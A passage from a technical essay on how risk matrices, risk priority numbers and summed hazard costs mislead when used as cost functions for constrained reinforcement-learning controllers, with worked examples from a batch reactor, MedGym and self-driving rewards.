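A matrix can do worse than chance when severe hazards are rare and frequent hazards are mild. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's example, a matrix with two bands on each axis. Hazards with two high ratings are high risk, those with two low ratings are low risk, and the rest are medium. Severity and frequency always add up to the same number, *z*, so a worse hazard is always a rarer one. With *z* = 0.75 and the bands divided at 0.5, the results include these:

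| Severity | Frequency | Rating | Severity × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | Medium | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal. The biggest risks on this line are therefore the hazards with two moderate values, which the matrix rates as low. Every medium hazard on the line is a smaller risk than every low one. A manager who always deals with a medium hazard before a low one will address the smaller risk first every time, while choosing at random would give the right order half the time.

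Real hazards rarely follow such a neat line, but in many assessments the more severe hazards are probably less frequent. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that risk management itself has this effect, because people work hardest to make the most serious events rare. In the batch reactor, too, foam-overs and seal leaks are frequent and fairly mild, while runaway reactions and relief discharges are rare and severe.

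Vatanpour and colleagues looked for ranking reversals among 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. The correlation between severity and frequency was −0.81, on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite rankings. Even so, the matrix never put a smaller risk in a higher category than a larger one. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added four invented hazards to fill a gap in the middle of the data.

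This is mildly reassuring, but the test was weak. None of the real infections fell in the two highest risk categories, so the matrix had few chances to be wrong. Risks within the low category alone differed by a factor of 1,000.

### Scores that count up and scores that count down

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for similar faults in risk matrices recommended in petroleum engineering papers. According to JPT, they searched an industry library, found 527 papers and dropped the 120 from before 2000. They then kept only those that promoted risk matrices as best practice and showed one in use, and removed repeats of the same example, which left 30. Most of these papers had inconsistently coloured matrices in which, for instance, some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

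They also found that the order of the hazards can depend on whether higher or lower numbers mean greater risk. On the reactor's five-point scales, the foam-over is in severity band 2 and likelihood band 4. If 5 is the worst band, it scores 8 and ranks below a hazard in band 3 on both axes, which scores 9. If the bands are renumbered so that 1 is the worst, the foam-over's ratings become 4 and 2 and the other hazard's stay at 3, so the scores are still 8 and 9. But a lower score is now worse, so the foam-over ranks first even though the engineers' estimates have not changed.

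Thomas and colleagues measure distortion with the lie factor, which compares the size of a difference in a chart with its size in the data. A logarithmic axis also changes apparent sizes, but it applies the same rule throughout, while a matrix score does not. On the reactor's severity scale, typical losses rise about tenfold from band 1 to band 2 and again from band 3 to band 4, but the first step doubles the score and the second raises it by only a third.

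Thomas and colleagues could not calculate the lie factor for any of the 30 papers, because none contained enough figures. A designer who inherited one of those assessments could not tell how far off its scores were without the underlying losses and frequencies.

### The risk priority number

The risk priority number multiplies three ordinal ratings, so it has even more room for reversals. Suppose that each step on a team's occurrence scale makes a failure ten times as common, and that a detection rating of 3 means that three failures in ten go unnoticed, a rating of 4 means four in ten, and so on. A coolant pump can fail in two ways, both with a severity of 8:

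| Failure | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number | Unnoticed failures, relative to the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 3 | 120 | 7.5 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 128 | 1 |

The first failure is ten times as common as the second and only slightly easier to notice, so it goes unnoticed 7.5 times as often. But the team would deal with the second failure first.

Good detection can also push a dangerous failure below a minor one in the ranking. A failure rated 9 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection has a risk priority number of 108, while a failure that is little more than an annoyance, rated 3, 7 and 6, has a number of 126. Krisper questions whether a hazard is any less severe just because someone can detect it. It is no less severe if nobody can act in time. But if a flow meter gives the operator time to stop the batch, detection does reduce the expected loss, so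 leaving detection out of the score would also be a mistake.

In 2019 the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a handbook that replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority". A table assigns high, medium or low priority to each combination of the three ratings, giving most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. The failure rated 9, 6 and 2 is now high priority, and the one rated 3, 7 and 6 is low priority.

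The table removes reversals in which easy detection hides a severe and fairly common failure. It does not rank failures by expected loss, so a mild failure that happens constantly can cause more total loss than a severe one with a higher priority. The car industry may well want that, because it cares more about preventing deaths than minor defects. But the change makes it harder to convert the ratings into a cost signal for a learner, because "high", "medium" and "low" carry even less information than a number from 1 to 1,000.

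### What a learner does with a reversal

Suppose the owner of the batch reactor judges each possible controller by its total risk score. A simulator estimates how often each hazard happens under that controller, the matrix assigns each frequency to a band, and the four resulting scores add up to a total, currently 36. These scores change whenever a hazard moves into a new band, unlike the fixed charges per event in the earlier example. The table shows the effect of four possible improvements.

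| Improvement | Score for that hazard | Fall in total score | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut seal leaks by 90% | 12 to 9 | 3 | $10,900 |
| Cut foam-overs by 90% | 8 to 6 | 2 | $72,900 |
| Cut seal leaks by 10% | 12 to 9 | 3 | $1,210 |
| Cut relief discharges by 10% | 8 to 4 | 4 | $121 |

If the first two reduce output by the same amount and the owner allows a total score of 33, the search will choose a controller that cuts seal leaks, because cutting foam-overs only brings the total down to 34. This fixes the wrong hazard first, and the owner gives up $62,000 a year. A committee with the same scores might make the same choice, but a member could point out that foam-overs are costing $81,000 a year, and the others could overrule the matrix.

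An optimiser will usually do worse than this, because it isn't limited to the committee's two options. Seal leaks happen 0.11 times a year, just above the boundary at 0.1, so a 10% cut lowers the score by the same 3 points as a 90% cut. Relief discharges are also just above a boundary. Cutting both by 10% lowers the total score from 36 to 29, which looks like a large improvement, but the expected loss falls by only $1,331 a year, or less than 1%.

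If the controller also filled the vessel to 9.9 tonnes, as in the earlier example, the plant's expected loss would rise from about $175,000 to $261,000 a year, but its total score would stay at 29. The matrix would then rate a plant with 49% more expected loss as about a fifth safer.

A search that tries many controllers and keeps those with low scores will also keep some that scored low by chance. An unchanged controller would average 11 relief discharges in 10,000 simulated years, but in about a third of such simulations it would have fewer than ten and fall into the lower band.

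### Better bands and better arithmetic

Paul Baybutt, a process safety consultant, published an article in 2016 on designing matrices to avoid reversals. Primatech's *Use of Risk Matrices in Process Safety* summarises its advice, which is to know what model of risk lies behind the matrix and to assign priorities to the cells carefully on that basis. For the reactor, the model is expected loss, and the band limits give the range for each cell:

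| Severity band and likelihood band | Score | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 (foam-over) | 8 | $1,000 to $100,000 |
| 3 and 3 | 9 | $1,000 to $100,000 |
| 4 and 2 (runaway reaction, relief discharge) | 8 | $1,000 to $100,000 |
| 3 and 4 (seal leak) | 12 | $10,000 to $1 million |

The first three cells cover the same range, so the extra point for the second is unjustified. Giving all three the same priority also removes the reversal between scores that count up and scores that count down. But the seal leak's cell covers larger losses on the whole, so even a careful designer would give it a higher priority. The seal leak is near the bottom of its range and the foam-over is near the top of its own, which no assignment of priorities to cells can correct.

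These scales are logarithmic, with each band covering losses or frequencies ten times those of the band below, so adding the band numbers instead of multiplying them is a simple way to follow Baybutt's advice. Cells with the same total then cover the same range of risk. Except in the lowest and highest bands, which have no fixed limit at one end, a hazard whose total is higher by two or more is always the larger risk. If the totals differ by one, the order can still be wrong, but by a factor of less than ten. According to Krisper, the car industry's ISO 26262 already works this way, with three roughly logarithmic scales whose ranks engineers add to find the required safety level.

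Adding severity and likelihood ratings can rank hazards differently from multiplying them. *What's right with risk matrices?* (Talbot, 2017), a risk consultant's defence of matrices, also adds the ratings but says that multiplying them would give the same priorities. The small leak from an earlier section costs $9,000 and happens ten times a year, which puts it in severity band 1 and likelihood band 5. A valve fault that costs $50,000 and happens once in 20 years is in severity band 2 and likelihood band 3. Adding gives the leak 6 and the fault 5, while multiplying gives the leak 5 and the fault 6. The leak's expected loss is $90,000 a year and the fault's is $2,500, so adding ranks them correctly here.

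Logarithmic axes also help with rare, severe hazards. If hazards ten times as severe are always one tenth as frequent, they all have the same expected loss, and adding the band numbers gives them nearly the same total. The matrix can't rank them, but it doesn't rank them backwards. E. S. Levine proposed logarithmic axes in 2012, mainly to reduce range compression, but Vatanpour and colleagues quote him as concluding that matrices are still "often uninformative and occasionally misleading" for hazards of this kind.

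The blood infections show one way that can happen. Vatanpour and colleagues used logarithmic scales, but their colours did not follow the totals of the severity and frequency categories. A very common, very mild virus in severity category 1 and frequency category 6 had a total of 7 and was rated low. Two of the invented hazards had totals of 6 and were rated medium, though the virus was at least six times as large a risk. Colouring the cells by their totals would have put the virus first.

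None of this corrects the learner's choice between the seal leak and the foam-over. Adding gives the seal leak 7 and the foam-over 6, and a 90% cut in either lowers the total by one point, so the learner has no reason to prefer the cut in foam-overs, which saves nearly seven times as much. A designer might instead number the bands 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 and multiply, which ranks the cells in the same order as adding. But the cut in seal leaks would then be worth 90,000 points and the cut in foam-overs 9,000, so the wrong choice would score ten times as high as the right one.

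### Matrices as an aid to discussion

Many defenders of risk matrices accept most of these criticisms. Talbot agrees that matrices can produce reversals, but says matrices mainly do harm when people use them alone. Their purpose is to start a discussion and sort a long list of risks into rough groups. If a hazard is among the ten most important, it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth. He recommends using a matrix with a precise description of each risk, clear definitions of the categories, and a separate comparison of the costs and benefits of each remedy.

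Talbot describes a pipe that leaks onto the floor of an office kitchen. The matrix gives a low rating to the risk of someone slipping, but the company should still fix the leak because a plumber can do it so cheaply. Cox likewise lists poor allocation of resources among the faults of matrices, because priorities alone leave out what each remedy costs. A constrained learner does account for the downside of a precaution, because any precaution that reduces output also reduces its reward. It can still choose badly if the precaution's benefit is scored incorrectly.

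Wolters Kluwer, a professional information and software company, suggests that teams spend less time debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and more time mapping out possible accidents and checking that the most important controls are reliable. Such a map would also help someone writing a cost function, because it shows which conditions lead to which accidents.

Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that risk matrices improve people's decisions. Sutherland and colleagues tested the narrower question of whether people understand them. In the first of their two experiments, 1,426 members of the British public compared flood risks using one of three kinds of matrix or a short paragraph of text. People with a standard matrix answered an average of 7.60 of 18 questions correctly, and those with text answered 7.21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with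 a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right did slightly better, averaging 7.75.

The labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 described earlier produced the largest improvement, in the second experiment. They should prevent reversals caused by readers assuming that the categories are evenly spaced. They don't affect reversals caused by a hazard's position within its cell, which the experiments did not test for. Most participants were not risk managers, who might read a matrix more skilfully.

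The defence is reasonable for a meeting of engineers, but a training process that has the total score as its only measure of safety uses the matrix in isolation, which Talbot warns against.

### Scoring a matrix against what happens

Weather services use risk matrices to decide when to warn the public, and ranking reversals in these matrices have led to a more thorough redesign. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, start from a matrix in which a forecaster gives separate probabilities for moderate, severe and extreme weather. A probability under 10% counts as unlikely and leads to no warning. Suppose one forecast gives each of the three outcomes a 9% chance, and another gives moderate weather an 11% chance and rules out the other two. Only the second forecast leads to a yellow warning, although the first implies a 27% chance of at least moderate weather.

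Taggart and Wilke remove this reversal by nesting the categories. The forecaster gives the probability of weather that is moderate or worse, severe or worse, and extreme, then marks one cell in each column, and the highest warning level among those cells applies. The first forecast becomes 27%, 18% and 9%, and now leads to at least a yellow warning. The same fix would suit a hazard worksheet in which a team has split one accident across several severity levels and every row looks unlikely.

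They also require the lowest warning level throughout the bottom row and the left column, as Cox's theorem does. Their reason is practical. The British Met Office's published matrix has yellow cells in its bottom row, and since severe weather is always at least "unlikely", reading the matrix literally would keep the country under a permanent warning. They acknowledge that the Met Office does not use its matrix so literally.

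The more original part of the framework is a score that compares forecasts with what happened, where lower is better. Its probability thresholds are based on the harm that mistakes cause. If failing to warn is three times as bad as a false alarm, the service should warn when the probability reaches 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. With a threshold of *p*, a false alarm adds *p* to the score, a missed event adds 1 − *p*, and a correct forecast adds nothing.

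This score rewards honest forecasts. If the forecaster believes that the probability of a flood is *q*, warning adds *p*(1 − *q*) to the score on average, and not warning adds (1 − *p*)*q*. Warning adds less exactly when *q* is above the threshold *p*, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by warning only then. An optimiser that forecasts floods would gain nothing by exaggerating the risk or by using a category boundary to conceal it.

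In their example, an invented town floods in three stages as its river rises:

| River height | What happens | Harm of a miss compared with a false alarm | Threshold | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 metres | A low road floods | Equal | 50% | 1 |
| Above 4 metres | The primary school closes | 3 times | 25% | 3 |
| Above 6 metres | Floodwater cuts off a third of the town | 4 times | 20% | 10 |

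The weights are local residents' judgments of how much each warning level matters. If the river rises above 6 metres without any warning, the forecaster has missed all three stages and scores 0.5 + 3 × 0.75 + 10 × 0.8 = 10.75. A false alarm at all three levels scores 3.25. Unlike the numbers on a typical matrix, the weights come from asking directly how much worse one mistake is than another. A designer could ask a plant's engineers the same kind of question.

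The score can't serve as a cost function for the reactor's controller, however, because it measures the quality of the forecast and assumes the forecaster can't influence the outcome, as with the flood. The controller affects how often the reactor runs away, so it could predict a runaway reaction with certainty, let it happen, and receive a perfect score of zero.

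## Adding several hazards into one cost

A constrained learner usually receives a single cost with a single budget, so a designer who has assigned a cost to each hazard still has to combine them. Adding the costs is correct if every loss is in dollars and the owner cares only about the yearly average. Otherwise, the total can rise when nothing in the plant has changed, or stay the same while disasters replace minor incidents.

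### Splitting and trading

The batch reactor's seal leak happens 0.11 times a year and scores 12. Suppose the company requires action on every row that scores 10 or more. The team investigates and finds that worn seals cause half of the leaks and a misaligned shaft causes the other half, so it replaces the row with one for each cause. At 0.055 a year, each cause falls into likelihood band 3 and scores 9. The seal leaks as often as before, but its leaks now add 18 to the total instead of 12, and neither row requires action. A learner that has to lower the total would put more effort into preventing seal leaks than before, while a manager who reads the worksheet row by row would ignore them.

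Expected losses avoid the problem, as they do for the runaway reaction's worksheet rows, because they add up to $12,100 a year no matter how finely the team divides the causes.

A single budget also lets the learner trade one hazard for another. Suppose that running the reactor hotter makes more product and less froth, but also more runaway reactions, and that the designer scores each event by its severity band, with 2 points for a foam-over and 4 for a runaway. If the learner halves the foam-overs, the total falls by 0.9 points a year, which leaves room for 0.225 extra runaways a year. With those added, the total is unchanged, but runaways happen about once in four years instead of once in 110, and the expected loss rises by about $2 million a year.

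Charging in dollars makes one runaway as expensive as 100 foam-overs, which rules out that exchange but still allows others. A controller that eliminated foam-overs would save $81,000 a year, enough to offset the cost of doubling the rate of runaways. An owner with hundreds of plants might accept this, but a company that has only one plant and could not survive a $9 million loss would not.

### Duration and overlap

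Many cost functions charge 1 for every time step in which something is wrong. With ten-second steps, a foam-over that lasts 50 minutes costs 300. A rupture that destroys the vessel also ends the episode, so it costs 1. Shortening the steps to five seconds would double the cost of the foam-over but leave the rupture at 1.

Raising the rupture's charge to 100 points would not be enough, because it would still be less than the foam-over's total charge. A controller's expected remaining cost 50 steps into a foam-over would be 250 points, so letting the vessel burst would reduce that cost by 150. The designer can avoid this by charging the foam-over's whole loss, $90,000, when it begins. If the loss grows with time, charging $300 a step is right, provided the rupture is also charged at its full loss.

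The same mistake occurs in rewards for self-driving cars. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car whose path is blocked by an obstacle that never moves. A person would wait, but a car that is penalized for every step without progress may receive a smaller total penalty if it crashes. With a penalty of 1 per step and 50 for a crash, waiting more than 50 steps adds up to a larger penalty than crashing. The later reward design in *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) gives no penalty when a car runs out of time, because cars sometimes have to wait at a junction.

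Overlap is a different kind of double counting, in which two costs measure the same harm, as in the earlier example of a cooling failure and the runaway it causes. It can also happen when two people write the worksheet. An equipment engineer might list "seal leak" and an environmental engineer "solvent vapour in the reactor hall", each with the full loss of $110,000. If every leak releases vapour, each one adds $220,000 to the learner's total cost, and leaks count twice as much relative to foam-overs as they should. The engineers could instead divide the loss, with perhaps $70,000 for repairs in one row and $40,000 for the clean-up in the other. Similarly, Abouelazm and colleagues left following distance out of the passenger comfort measure in their 2025 reward because the risk term already covered it.

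### Equal averages, unequal worst years

Even without these errors, a total expected cost doesn't show how losses are spread across years. The foam-over and the runaway reaction both have an expected loss of $81,000 a year. If foam-overs happen independently of one another, the plant has an average of 4.3 of them in the worst 1% of years for foam-overs and loses about $385,000. If the plant can have at most one runaway a year, runaways happen in 0.9% of years, with a loss of $9 million each time. Nine in ten of the worst 1% of years for runaways therefore have one, and the average loss across those worst years is $8.1 million. That is about 21 times the foam-over figure, but the two hazards count equally toward a budget on expected cost.

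### How two recent benchmarks add costs

In most of their 2026 simulated robot tasks, Tomilin and colleagues add several costs together. In the hardest version of one navigation task, a robot moves among 12 hazardous zones that it can pass through and eight solid obstacles. The cost adds up every contact with an obstacle and every step inside a zone. The algorithm P3O averaged a cost of 23.5 against a budget of 25, so it counts as safe. The total doesn't show whether the robot mostly brushed the edges of zones or mostly ran into obstacles.

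Another task, in which a two-legged robot walks along a path with hazards, accounts for duration explicitly. The robot incurs a cost at each step for putting a foot in a hazard, and a separate one-off cost if it falls, which ends the episode. This works as long as the cost of falling exceeds the cost the robot would avoid by ending the episode early.

Tomilin and colleagues use the same budget of 25 for episodes that run from 200 to 2,000 steps. At a cost of 1 per unsafe step, the shortest episodes can be unsafe for 12.5% of their steps and the longest for only 1.25%. Even when episodes have the same number of steps, the budget can allow different amounts of unsafe time. In the task with a speed limit, 25 steps last 1.25 seconds for a four-legged robot and 0.375 seconds for a humanoid, because their simulations cover different amounts of time per step, so an engineer shouldn't copy the budget.

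A medical benchmark shows more clearly what a sum can permit. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, simulate intensive care patients so that researchers can test treatment policies. One group of simulated patients has acute hypotension, a dangerous drop in mean blood pressure to below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The controller sets fluids, oxygen and vasopressors. Its cost at each step is the sum of four terms, each with a cap:

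| Measurement | Charge starts | Charge reaches its cap | Cap | Value that costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure | above 85 mmHg | 105 mmHg | 2 | 90 mmHg |
| Lactate in the blood | above 2 mmol/L | 6 mmol/L | 2 | 3 mmol/L |
| Urine output | below 0.5 mL/kg/h | 0.17 mL/kg/h | 1 | 0.33 mL/kg/h |
| Oxygen pressure in arterial blood | below 60 mmHg | 0 mmHg | 1 | 30 mmHg |

The last column gives the exchange rates between hazards. A mean blood pressure of 90 mmHg, which is normal in a healthy adult, has the same cost as an arterial oxygen pressure of 30 mmHg, which is an immediate threat to life. The oxygen term reaches its cap only when the blood contains no oxygen.

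The budget is an average cost of 0.8 per step. A patient whose other measurements were normal could have an oxygen pressure of 12 mmHg throughout the stay and still meet the budget, although nobody would survive this. Because the budget is an average, low costs at other times or for other patients can also offset high ones. A patient with a blood pressure of 105, a lactate of 6, almost no urine and an oxygen pressure of 30 costs 5.5 per step. With one decision an hour, the controller could leave a patient in this state for almost seven hours of a 48-hour stay, or one patient in seven for the whole stay, if the remaining hours or patients cost nothing.

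The caps create another problem: once a patient has passed one, further worsening in that measurement doesn't raise the cost. The reward partly makes up for this with a separate, uncapped penalty for lactate, so a rise from 6 to 10 still lowers the reward. But the reward's penalty for high blood pressure stops growing at about 102 mmHg, and the cost stops growing at 105. A controller that has driven the pressure to 180 therefore improves neither term by bringing it down to 110.

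Some of the terms overlap. High lactate and low urine output can both result from poor blood flow, so the learner may be penalized twice for one failure. This is defensible, since kidney damage is a separate harm. The overlap between reward and cost is harder to justify. The reward penalizes each unit of lactate above 2 by 0.5, and the cost adds a further penalty of 0.5 times the Lagrange multiplier, up to the cap. The reward has no such penalty for urine output or oxygen, so the weight of lactate relative to them differs from the one in the table and changes with the multiplier.

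Low blood pressure, the emergency being treated, appears in the reward but not in the cost, yet Wang and colleagues measure safety by the share of time that pressure stays at or above 65 mmHg. Policies trained on a model of the whole patient population kept it there about 53% of the time, compared with 96% for the best policies trained on models of individual patients. Average lactate under the population policies was about 3.6. A patient with a steady lactate of 3.6 would use up the budget of 0.8 on that term alone, so these policies may well have exceeded it.

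### A budget for each hazard

The most direct way to stop trading is to give each hazard its own cost and its own limit. The problem becomes:

maximise R(π) subject to C₁(π) ≤ *d*₁, C₂(π) ≤ *d*₂, and so on for every hazard.

The algorithm then keeps a separate multiplier for each limit and subtracts λ₁(C₁ − *d*₁) + λ₂(C₂ − *d*₂) + … from the reward. If runaways exceed their limit, only their multiplier rises, and reducing foam-overs cannot lower it.

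In the hypotension example, the designer could divide the budget of 0.8 into four budgets of 0.2. A patient with a steady oxygen pressure could then go no lower than 48 mmHg, instead of 12. A low blood pressure cost could no longer offset a lack of oxygen. Each budget would still apply to an average over time and across patients, so a patient could still be much worse for part of the stay.

Separate limits may conflict, however. In MedGym's simulated patients, too little blood flow raises lactate, but so does too much vasopressor, which also reduces urine output. For some patients, there may be no dose that satisfies every limit. The multipliers of the violated limits would then keep rising, and the policy would depend on how fast each rose and when the designer stopped training.

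Separate budgets also rule out some trades that the owner would want. Suppose the reactor's controller can prevent a runaway by opening the relief valve early, but has to do this five times for every runaway it prevents because it can't tell which batches would recover on their own. Preventing 0.004 runaways a year saves $36,000, and the 0.02 extra relief discharges cost $22,000, so the owner gains $14,000 a year. But relief discharges would rise from 0.0011 to 0.0211 a year, so a limit anywhere near their present rate would prevent this trade.

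Separate budgets don't solve the splitting problem either. Suppose each row of the worksheet has a limit of 0.1 events a year. Seal leaks that happen 0.11 times a year break the limit if they are listed in one row, but not if they are split into two rows of 0.055 each. The designer should therefore set a budget for each harm and compare it with the total frequency of that harm's causes. This also keeps the number of budgets manageable, which matters because the algorithm needs enough simulated events for each budget to tell whether the policy meets it. Berducci and Grosu (2022) note in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that a realistic self-driving car has to meet more than 200 requirements.

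### Limits on the worst outcomes

A tail measure summarises only the worst outcomes, so it can separate hazards that have the same average. The most common one is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, define it for a cost C and a level β as

CVaR = E[C | C ≥ VaR],

where VaR, the value at risk, is the smallest amount that the cost stays at or below with a probability of at least β. With β = 0.99, this is meant to be the average cost in the worst 1% of cases. A designer could replace the usual limit on expected cost with a limit on CVaR.

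The formula works for costs that vary smoothly but can fail badly for rare accidents. The reactor has no runaway in 99.1% of years, so the value at risk for runaways at the 99% level is zero. Every year has a loss of at least zero, so the formula averages over all years and gives $81,000, the ordinary mean. For foam-overs it gives about $378,000, which makes the nuisance look far worse than the disaster. A version that handles such losses correctly is

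CVaR = the smallest value, over all *x*, of *x* + E[max(C − *x*, 0)] / (1 − β).

For runaways, the best *x* is zero, so the result is $81,000 / 0.01 = $8.1 million, as before. For foam-overs, the best *x* is $360,000, the loss from four foam-overs, and the result is about $385,000.

Enwerem and colleagues tested a tail measure on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a series of goals among ten restricted areas and ten obstacles. They trained it with no safety term, with a penalty based on the average violation cost, and with a penalty based on CVaR. Each robot then ran 100 test episodes:

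| Safety term in training | Goals reached | Average violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 239 | 0.05 |
| Average cost | 329 | 0.06 |
| CVaR | 448 | 0.05 |

The robot trained with CVaR reached far more goals, but its average violation cost was no lower than without a safety term. The table doesn't give the CVaR of the test episodes, so we can't tell whether the worst ones improved. The experiment is better evidence that the penalty helped the robot do its task than that it made the robot safer. Enwerem and colleagues call β = 0.5 risk-neutral, but in their formula β = 0 gives the ordinary average and β = 0.5 averages the worst half of outcomes.

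Tail measures are difficult to estimate mainly because there is so little data. In 100 simulated years, the worst 1% is a single year. The estimated CVaR is zero in the four in ten such simulations that have no runaway, and $9 million in the rest. Enwerem and colleagues estimated the tail from batches of 128 recorded costs, so the worst 5% was about six costs. Because batches often contain almost no extreme costs, they smoothed the data with a standard technique. Smoothing makes the estimate steadier, but the shape of the tail then depends largely on the smoothing method.

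A tail limit also gives the learner little reason to prevent frequent losses. For foam-overs and runaways together, the average loss in the worst 1% of years is about $8.22 million. Eliminating every foam-over would save the owner $81,000 a year on average but lower this figure by only 1.5%. An owner who cares about both kinds of loss needs limits on both the average loss and the tail.

### Strict priority orders

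If two limits conflict, someone has to decide which one gives way. A strict priority order, which mathematicians call lexicographic, settles this in advance. The designer ranks the hazards. The algorithm finds the lowest achievable cost for the top hazard and keeps only the policies that achieve it. Among those, it keeps the ones with the lowest cost for the next hazard, and so on down the list. It then picks the remaining policy with the highest reward. In symbols, starting from the set Π₀ of all policies,

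Πᵢ = the policies in Πᵢ₋₁ whose cost Cᵢ is within εᵢ of the lowest that any policy in Πᵢ₋₁ achieves,

where εᵢ is a tolerance, zero in the strictest version.

In an example from Berducci and Grosu with three ranks, a cart balancing a pole has to reach a target on the far side of an obstacle that hangs above the track. The safety requirements come first: the pole must not fall or hit the obstacle, and the cart must stay on the track. Reaching the target comes next, and keeping the pole comfortably close to upright comes last. An upright pole would hit the obstacle, so the cart has to tilt it to get through. If the comfortable angle were a hard limit, the cart could not reach the target, but the ranking allows it to tilt the pole past that angle.

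With zero tolerance, the lower-ranked hazards hardly ever matter, because two policies almost never tie exactly on the first. Suppose runaways rank above foam-overs, and a new setting lowers runaways from 0.009 to 0.0089 a year but raises foam-overs from 0.9 to 50. The setting saves $900 a year in runaways and adds $4.4 million in foam-overs, but an algorithm following the strict order would adopt it. The algorithm would also never start a batch, since an empty reactor has no runaways.

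A tolerance fixes this by letting the algorithm treat small differences as ties. If it keeps every policy with at most 0.01 runaways a year, it can choose among them first by foam-overs and then by output. But the designer has to choose the tolerance, which is much like choosing a budget. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues raise this objection to a driving system with four ranked goals and a threshold for each. They add that a strict order can't represent two goals of equal importance. When the limits conflict, an order with tolerances is still more useful than a plain set of budgets, because it determines which limit the algorithm relaxes.

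### Weights that follow a hierarchy

Most algorithms need a single number, so some designers try to build the priority order into the weights. If a controller can break each rule at most once per episode, the designer can assign a cost of 1 to breaking the lowest-priority rule, 2 to the next, then 4, 8 and so on. Each cost is larger than all the lower ones combined (8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1), so an episode that breaks a higher-priority rule always has a higher total cost than one that breaks only lower-priority rules.

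These weights grow very quickly. With 200 ranked rules, the largest would be about 8 × 10^59. If a controller can break each rule at every step of a 1,000-step episode, doubling isn't enough, and each weight has to be 1,001 times the one below. Four ranked rules then need weights of 1 and roughly a thousand, a million and a billion. A network that learns to predict the resulting costs will fit the largest ones and treat the smallest as noise.

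The weights also preserve the order only when outcomes are certain. With charges of 1 and 1,001, a one in 2,000 chance of breaking the higher rule has an expected charge of about 0.5. The learner will therefore choose that risk over breaking the lower rule once for certain. This choice may be sensible, but it doesn't give the higher rule strict priority.

Abouelazm and colleagues use much gentler weights in their 2025 reward for self-driving cars. Progress and collision risk have a weight of 1, driving style 0.25, and comfort 0.0625. Crashing or leaving the road ends the episode with a penalty of up to 50. Each weight exceeds the sum of the lower ones within a single step, but not across several steps. Five steps of the worst driving style add up to a penalty of 1.25, which is more than the penalty for one step at the highest collision risk.

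They trained cars to cross simulated junctions without traffic lights, adding parts of the reward one at a time. In the densest traffic, the results were:

| Reward | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic rules and progress | 21.2% | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| With driving style and comfort added | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| With collision risk added as well | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

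Adding the risk term cut collisions by more than a third, but one car in eight now left the road, which none had done before. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off. The weights may partly explain it. A car is penalized for risk at every step it spends close to other vehicles, and 50 steps at the highest risk add up to the same penalty as driving off the road once. Overall, the share of cars that either collided or left the road still fell from 62.7% to 51.6%. Whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on what is beside the road, but the penalty is the same for driving onto a grass verge as for driving onto a pavement full of people.

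### Harm to people, the environment and property

Costs are hardest to add when the hazards cause different kinds of harm. The American military standard puts a death, irreversible environmental damage and a loss of $10 million in the same severity category. This works for deciding which hazards deserve a senior manager's attention, but a cost function built on these categories would assign the same cost to a death as to the loss of $10 million of equipment.

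Suppose the reactor's controller finds a way to save $50,000 a year in equipment damage that also raises the chance of a worker's death by 0.002 a year. At $10 million per death, the added risk costs $20,000 a year, so the controller would accept it. Many people would object that no saving on equipment makes up for a death. They might also object that the owner keeps the $50,000 while the workers take the risk. The second objection seems to me harder to answer, because it holds even if $10 million is the right figure.

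The usual reply is that any operating plant accepts some risk of death in return for its product, so a designer who refuses to state a price still sets one implicitly. Constrained learning makes that price explicit. If the owner sets a separate limit on expected deaths and training ends with a multiplier of $30 million, the controller is giving up $30 million of product for each death it prevents at the margin.

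Separate budgets still put a price on deaths, but that price now depends on how hard it is to meet the limit set by the owner or a regulator. The controller can't use savings on equipment to justify deaths above the limit, which answers much of the objection about who gains and who bears the risk. A priority order that puts people first would go further, but without a tolerance it would give up any amount of product and accept any amount of pollution for the smallest reduction in risk to people.

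The case for separate budgets is much weaker when the harm is of the same kind. Suppose a company set one limit on deaths from runaways and another on deaths from seal leaks, and the multipliers were $50 million and $2 million per death. Allowing slightly more runaway deaths would yield enough extra product to offset what would be lost by preventing about 25 times as many leak deaths. Unless the two hazards threaten different groups of people, the company would do better to set one limit on total deaths.

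## Setting prices and limits in real units

Every cost and limit needs a value, whether the learner has one budget or several. If the costs are in dollars per event and the limits in failures per year, engineers can compare them with accident records and the company's safety targets. They can also work out how dangerous a controller must be before the learner does better by shutting the plant down.

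### From bands to dollars

If the assessment gives only a severity band and nobody can supply a better estimate, the designer can use the band's geometric midpoint, which is the square root of the product of its limits. For a band from $1 million to $10 million, this is about $3.16 million. The true loss lies within the band, so this estimate is wrong by a factor of at most about 3.2, whereas the ordinary midpoint, $5.5 million, could be 5.5 times too high. A designer who also needs a frequency can take the geometric midpoint of a ten-fold likelihood band. The two errors multiply, so the expected loss could be wrong by a factor of up to 10.

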